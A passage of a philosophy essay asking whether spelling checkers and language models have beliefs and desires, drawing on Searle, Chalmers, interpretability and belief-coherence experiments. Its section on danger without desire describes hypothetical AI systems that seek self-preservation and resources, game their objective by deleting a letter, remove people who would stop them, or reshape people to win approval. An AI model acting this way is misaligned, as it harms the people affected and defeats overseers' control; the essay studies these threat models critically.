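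A more serious objection is that Cal's numerals mean something only to us. Hauser thinks Dretske's version is better than Searle's because Dretske says what is missing, namely the right causal connections between signs and things. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote about things she couldn't see or hear. Numbers also don't cause anything, so it's unclear what causal connection with them Cal could lack. Hauser suggests that counting its own key presses would be enough of a connection. Rapaport doubts that Cal can do that, but points out that it links the numerals on its buttons to its internal states, and the operation signs to operations.

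Finally, someone might object that a thing that can only calculate isn't really calculating, because thinking requires many connected abilities. Hauser asks us to imagine a laptop, Sparky, that runs the same procedure as Cal. It would be odd to say that Sparky adds and Cal doesn't, just because Sparky can also do other things. He wants to know which other abilities are necessary and why.

Rapaport answers that "thinking" can mean having at least one mental ability or having most of them. He finds it true but unexciting that Cal thinks in the minimal sense. Cal doesn't think in the maximal sense, since it has no general understanding of arithmetic and can't set itself problems. Similarly, Rapaport says thermostats have beliefs, but only in a very weak sense of "belief". He also wonders how simple a device can be and still think. A calculator that can add only 2 and 3 might still think, but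 it is harder to say this of a card with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He suspects that the boundary lies between devices that execute programs and things like printed tables, which do nothing.

Hauser rejects the idea of two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. His cat has fewer mental abilities than he has, but when he says that she wants to go out, "wants" means the same thing as when he says it of a person. If thinking comes in degrees, as Rapaport says, then Cal has a little of what people have a lot of. Hauser adds that the claim is far from trivial, since Searle and Dretske deny that a calculator literally calculates.

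Hauser is right that a difference in amount doesn't create a new meaning, but his first premise is open to doubt. A person who counts the passengers entering a station is thinking, and a turnstile counts them too. If "counting" means anything that produces the right total, it isn't always thinking. We could use the word only for what the person does, but then we need a reason to believe that the turnstile counts. Hauser's reason for saying that Cal calculates is that he could follow Cal's procedure himself and would be calculating if he did. Ruth can likewise follow the spelling checker's procedure when she looks up drug names. But she follows it because of her beliefs about the dictionary, and sharing the procedure doesn't give the checker those beliefs.

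Even if we accept Hauser's conclusion, it doesn't settle whether the checker believes or wants anything. By "thinking" he means having at least one mental property, and checking spelling might be the only one the checker has. To show that it also has a little belief, he would need to show that any part of belief, however small, is still belief. On the functional account, a part of belief is no more a small belief than a brick is a small house. A failed lookup adjusts to the text, as a belief does, but that alone doesn't show that the checker has even a little belief.

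## Whether the conclusion extends to more capable machines

Searle's example was a spelling checker, but he applied his conclusion to every computer, including machines far more capable than any that existed in 2014. He then claimed that a superintelligent machine could not set out on its own to destroy us, because it would have no beliefs, desires or motivations. This second claim needs a separate argument, because a computer might kill people even if it doesn't want anything.

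### From one program to every computer

One commenter objected in 2022 that a single spelling program can't support a conclusion about all computers. Similarly, a zoologist who dissects a sponge and finds no brain can't conclude that no animal has one.

The objection is fair, but Searle's argument does not need the example. Premise 1 is about what makes any claim about beliefs and desires literally true, and premise 4 excludes any state that could not become conscious. Neither depends on how simple a program is. To reach a conclusion about a particular machine, Searle must add that none of that machine's states could become conscious. Most people will grant this for a program that looks strings up in a list, but it is much harder to establish for every computer anyone might build.

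Other reasons for denying that the checker has beliefs are easier to accept, but they apply to fewer machines.

| Reason for denying that the checker has beliefs | Which other computers it covers |
|---|---|
| Nothing in it could become conscious | Any computer of which this is true |
| A list and a lookup explain all its marks | Only programs about as simple |
| It draws no inferences and never tries another means | Only programs that lack these abilities |
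| People assigned its function | Perhaps not programs that acquire functions through training |

Someone who denies that the checker believes anything because it is so simple does not yet have a reason to say the same about a more complicated program. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that language models have minds, accuse many sceptics of forgetting this. These sceptics infer from the fact that a language model continues text that it *just* continues text. By the same reasoning, a hundred-dollar bill would be just dyed cloth, and therefore worthless, because it is made of dyed linen and cotton.

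A more careful sceptic would add that text prediction explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to show this. They also argue that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove. This dilemma gives less support to the claim that a spelling checker has beliefs, because the only evidence for that claim is the red marks, and anyone with a copy of the word list can explain every one of them.

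### Danger without desire

Searle accepts that behaviour is all that matters for many purposes. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he writes, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He makes an exception for a malicious superintelligence, because its malice would have to be real. His reasoning seems to be this:

1. A computer could intentionally set out to destroy us only if it had a real motivation to do so.
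2. Nothing can have a real motivation unless it is capable of consciousness.
3. Computers are not capable of consciousness.
4. Therefore, no computer could intentionally set out to destroy us.
5. Therefore, there is no real danger that superintelligent computers will kill us all by themselves.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, since many things without intentions kill people. Searle knows that machines can kill, and he finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognise. To reach step 5, he needs a reason to think that a machine without real desires couldn't do something destructive that nobody had told it to do.

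The mathematician Olle Häggström argues that there is no such reason. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he accepts for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires. He calls whatever plays the part of a desire in a computer a "z-desire", where the "z" stands for "zombie". According to Häggström, Searle has admitted that a program running on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, or to wipe out humanity. Her computer duplicate could therefore form the corresponding z-desires, and it would act on them as she would on her desires.

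His other example is a chess program. Part of the program scores each position, using a formula with many adjustable numbers. The program plays many fast games against versions of itself and keeps the numbers that lead to wins. It may end up giving high scores to positions that combine certain pawn structures with two rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. Its z-desire to win has produced a z-desire to put its rooks on the c-file when the pawns are arranged in those ways.

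Häggström compares this to Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine programmed to produce as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it, so it forms a z-desire to get rid of them. If a chess program can acquire a new aim without instructions, Häggström sees no reason why this machine couldn't.

The chess program shows that a machine without real desires can acquire aims that nobody gave it. But the program only makes chess moves, so the example can't show how likely a more general machine is to acquire a deadly aim. That likelihood depends on what the machine can do and how people build it, and Searle's argument isn't about either.

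### Getting exactly what you ask for

A January 2015 MIRI article quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others rather than Searle. Russell is worried about machines that make high-quality decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". He defines a decision's quality as the expected value of its results, according to a function that the designers have presumably specified. This function may leave out things that people care about. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

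Russell explains the first problem mathematically. Suppose the state of the world depends on *n* variables, but the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the others to extreme values if this improves its score even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible for them.

A spelling program could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company builds a powerful program that can make any edit to a document, and its only objective is to minimise the number of unlisted words. Deleting Ruth's whole letter would give it a perfect score, and so would adding every string in the letter to the word list. The objective doesn't measure whether the letter still says what Ruth meant. That omission can explain why the program deletes the letter, without supposing that it hates letters.

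Programs have already done great harm without malice. MIRI mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective software made millions of trades in forty-five minutes.

Searle says that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of the board or of anything else. MIRI responds by imagining someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue is steering. She would want to know how good its moves were, and learning that it wasn't really playing wouldn't help her. Bostrom's argument concerns a machine that is as good at rearranging the physical world as Deep Blue was at rearranging chess pieces, so the argument doesn't need the machine to have true intentionality.

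Hibbard disputes a different remark in the review, where Searle writes that anyone trying to create an artificial brain must get the inner mental processes right, and that otherwise "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard thinks this is backwards, because the danger of artificial intelligence lies in its behaviour. They seem to be answering different questions, since Searle is concerned with what it takes to recreate a mind and Hibbard with whether people would survive it.

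One danger Hibbard lists is a computer that modifies the source of approval for its actions, for example by modifying people. A checker that learned from whether Ruth accepted its marks could in principle do this if it were powerful enough. It might get more approval by changing Ruth's standards than by finding more of her mistakes.

Floridi, the other author under review, thought Searle and the people who feared superintelligence were both wrong. In his 2015 newsletter article *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, he says that digital technologies do more and more things better than people without thinking, just as a dishwasher cleans dishes without thinking. He locates the serious risk in people who misuse these technologies, and calls fear of superintelligence laughable because nobody knows how to engineer true AI. But his point about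 dishwashers weakens this reason, because if machines can outperform people at one task after another without true intelligence, our not knowing how to create it doesn't protect us from them.

### What Searle could still maintain

These replies do not refute Searle's literal claim, which is that computers would not set out to destroy us *intentionally*, on the basis of their own beliefs and desires. Häggström grants this for the sake of argument, and Russell's and Bostrom's arguments do not depend on its being false. If Searle is right, a machine that killed people would not be cruel or deserve blame, and only the people who built or used it could be guilty.

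Real desires might also matter for the machine's own sake. Switching off a computer with only z-desires would not disappoint it. MIRI accepts that if a machine were conscious, people would have to consider its happiness, though this wouldn't necessarily change how dangerous it was.

Searle could defend his conclusion about danger if a machine had to be conscious to plan as well as a person does. A computer that couldn't become conscious would then never be capable enough to defeat humanity. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, because we don't know what consciousness does for human thinking. But Searle can't easily use this defence if he also accepts that a program could duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour without being conscious.

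So the argument about danger doesn't depend on whether machines have beliefs and desires. That question is still interesting in its own right, and researchers can now study programs that do far more than match strings.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Researchers have nearly complete access to what happens inside a language model, which they don't have with people. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using this access to build a "thought log", a running record of what a system takes to be true and what its goals are. He stresses that finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know whether the system takes a proposition to be true or aims to make it true.

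Chalmers reviews several methods of finding such states. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how a language model called GPT-J completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it normally adds "Paris". They scrambled the model's internal activity for the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer output "Paris", then restored parts of the original activity to see which ones brought "Paris" back. The activity just before the output was important, and some activity in a middle layer of the network was also especially important.

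Researchers can alter that layer to make the model output "Rome" instead. The altered model also outputs advice to fly to Rome when people say they want to see the Eiffel Tower. Because this edit changes related answers, it resembles changing a belief much more than adding a word to a spelling checker's list does.

But the change doesn't spread as far as a change of belief would. If someone convinced Ruth that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, she would mention it when a friend asked which towers Rome has, but the altered model doesn't produce "the Eiffel Tower" when given the words "Rome has a tower called". It also handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that the edited states concern words more than the things they stand for.

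In another experiment, from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello. They used a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity which squares held black or white tiles. Because a probe might pick up a correlation that the network never uses, the researchers also altered the activity that corresponded to a black tile on one square so that it corresponded to a white one. The network then chose moves that suited a white tile, so this activity was affecting its choices as a belief about the board would. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise argues that internal representations partly drive what language models do.

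*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four tests that an internal state should pass to count as a belief: it should usually be true, fit with other such states, occur across different subjects, and help produce what the system does. The Othello states do well on the last test, but they belong to a network that deals only with Othello. The edited state about the Eiffel Tower affects several kinds of answer but fits poorly with the rest of the model's output. A spelling checker's failed lookup helps produce the red line and is usually right about misspellings, but it has almost no other states to fit with and covers only one subject.

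Chalmers points out that these methods work mainly for states like belief. To train a probe, researchers must already know which propositions are true, and there is no similar record of a model's goals. A model may mention a goal when it writes out its reasoning, but this text can leave out or misstate what led to its answer.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Another approach is to test whether attributing beliefs to a model predicts what it will do, without examining its internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from a view close to Dennett's and credit Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman with summarising it in 2025.

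Smolin and Wilder had models judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each of these three tasks, they used 500 cases and asked for sixteen separate responses to each case. They asked for probabilities in some questions and for decisions in others, such as whether to vote a player out of the game.

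If a model has a degree of belief that the player is the werewolf, that one number should help to predict all sixteen responses. The researchers called the number *z* and estimated it from some of the responses in order to predict others. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed this relation:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and α and β are numbers fitted separately for each kind of decision. Since β must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The formula's simplicity matters because a sufficiently complicated rule could derive any behaviour from a single number, whereas this one can succeed only if the responses rise and fall together.

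For the most capable models, predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much less predictable. For the best models, just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together.

The researchers also presented the same decision in different ways. Suppose a model can accept a bet that gains two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point if he isn't. If p is the probability that he is the werewolf, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is more than one third. The model should therefore accept the bet in the same cases in which it would act if told to act whenever the probability exceeded one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest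 model tested this way.

This is better evidence of a belief-like role than anything a spelling checker provides. In a strong model, one state seems to combine with different instructions to produce different decisions, much as Ruth's beliefs combine with her desires. Predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted their formula on two subjects and tested it on the third.

Still, coherence of this kind isn't enough for belief. Suppose a hospital writes an ordinary program that calculates the probability of kidney disease from a patient's records and then answers sixteen questions by applying fixed rules to the result. That one number would predict its answers perfectly, but few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill. The language models differ in that nobody wrote such rules into them and they can apply the same pattern to a game of Werewolf.

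The experiment also leaves open what *z* represents. It might be the model's degree of belief that the player is the werewolf, or it might track how likely a sensible person who had read the transcript would be to say so. These usually go together, so they would predict similar responses, just as "misspelled" and "not on the list" both fit most of a checker's red lines. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also tested only single decisions, and suggest that future research look at other tasks.

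Another of their experiments raises the question of *who* would have the belief. They had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So the same model may seem to believe different things in different conversations, and "the model believes it" may not be specific enough.

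*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, also relies on consistency. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so the test first needs a way to find out what a model believes. It counts an answer as a belief if the model's answers to related questions agree with it. Larger models pass these checks more often, which makes the test more useful, but consistency alone doesn't show belief. A well-edited encyclopedia, which believes nothing, also gives the same location for the Eiffel Tower on every page that mentions it. Consistency is better evidence of belief when it also guides what a system does, as in the decisions that Smolin and Wilder studied.

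### Whether a language model wants anything

There is less evidence about desires. In the betting experiment, the researchers told the models what counted as a good result, so the experiment shows how well models pursue aims that people give them, not that they have any of their own.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. Preferences are coherent if they don't contradict one another. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. When a model has enough coherent preferences, researchers can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model prefers whichever outcome has the higher number.

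Coherent preferences aren't enough for desire, since a football league table ranks its teams without contradiction but doesn't want any of them to win. A desire also has to lead to action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They find good evidence that language models have internal representations, but consider it an open question whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would involve.

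The question is more pressing for agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a report on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents that described their motivation. We can ask whether the agents really have this motivation or only behave as if they do.

Searle would say that describing an agent as wanting something is only a metaphor, like a gardener's remark that his lawn is thirsty, unless the agent is capable of consciousness. But saying that an agent wanted one thing and not another also implies something about what it would have done if it could have had only one of them. That claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of the agent's mind, and someone trying to prevent the same behaviour needs to know whether it is true.

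Chalmers introduces "generalized propositional attitudes" to describe such cases without first deciding whether they involve minds. These attitudes resemble beliefs and desires but don't have to be mental. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. The claim about its goal is literally true under Chalmers's definition, which doesn't require a goal to be mental. Searle could accept this, as he accepts that computers have "memory". He would deny only that the thermostat *wants* the room to be warmer. Chalmers thinks that "belief" may cover several notions, and that disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly about words.

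### Two extreme verdicts

Cappelen and Dever reject this sort of compromise. They start from an ordinary observation, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and deny that this is metaphor, loose talk or pretence. They argue that mental states come in connected networks, so a system that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, desires and other mental states.

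People also say a spelling checker "thinks" they have made a mistake, but Ruth would probably withdraw that remark if someone asked whether she meant it, and a short explanation of the word list would leave her no reason to insist. Otherwise, an argument that starts from ordinary observations might seem to lead from this one to a complete mind. Someone who has discussed a difficult letter with a chatbot for an hour may be less willing to take back the claim that it understood them.

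Cappelen and Dever also answer the charge that language models lack intrinsic intentionality. They argue that the models either meet conditions like this or don't need to meet them to be thinkers. But they deliberately leave consciousness out of their case, so they can't persuade anyone who accepts premise 4. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects instead that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be.

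Whether a machine must be conscious to have beliefs and desires depends on the theory of belief and desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sorts the main theories by what they imply for agents built on language models. Such agents have beliefs and desires on dispositional accounts based only on behaviour, and on views like Dennett's. On many versions of these theories, so do some simpler systems that don't produce sentences. But the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have experiences as part of belief, so on his view a machine would need experiences to be clearly a believer. A machine would also need feelings to want anything if desire consists partly in pleasure.

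At the other extreme, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that what a chatbot writes doesn't even have literal meaning. They say words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions. One of their reasons is that sometimes only a speaker's intention can settle what an ambiguous expression refers to. When Ruth says "I checked the proofs", which kind of proofs she means depends on what she has in mind. They think a chatbot that produces the same sentence has nothing in mind.

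This goes further than Searle needs to. A red line under "recieve" has derived meaning, although nobody intended that particular line. A chatbot's sentence "'Recieve' is misspelled" could have derived meaning in much the same way, since its readers share a language in which those words have a settled use. The sentence could even be true, whether or not the chatbot believes it.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that language models have unified beliefs or intentions, but recommends using such words only for carefully specified functional roles. By that standard, "the model believes that this player is the werewolf" could be a useful scientific claim if it meant that a single state of the model explains its probability estimates, bets and votes. The corresponding claim about a list-based spelling checker would mean only that a word was not in its list.
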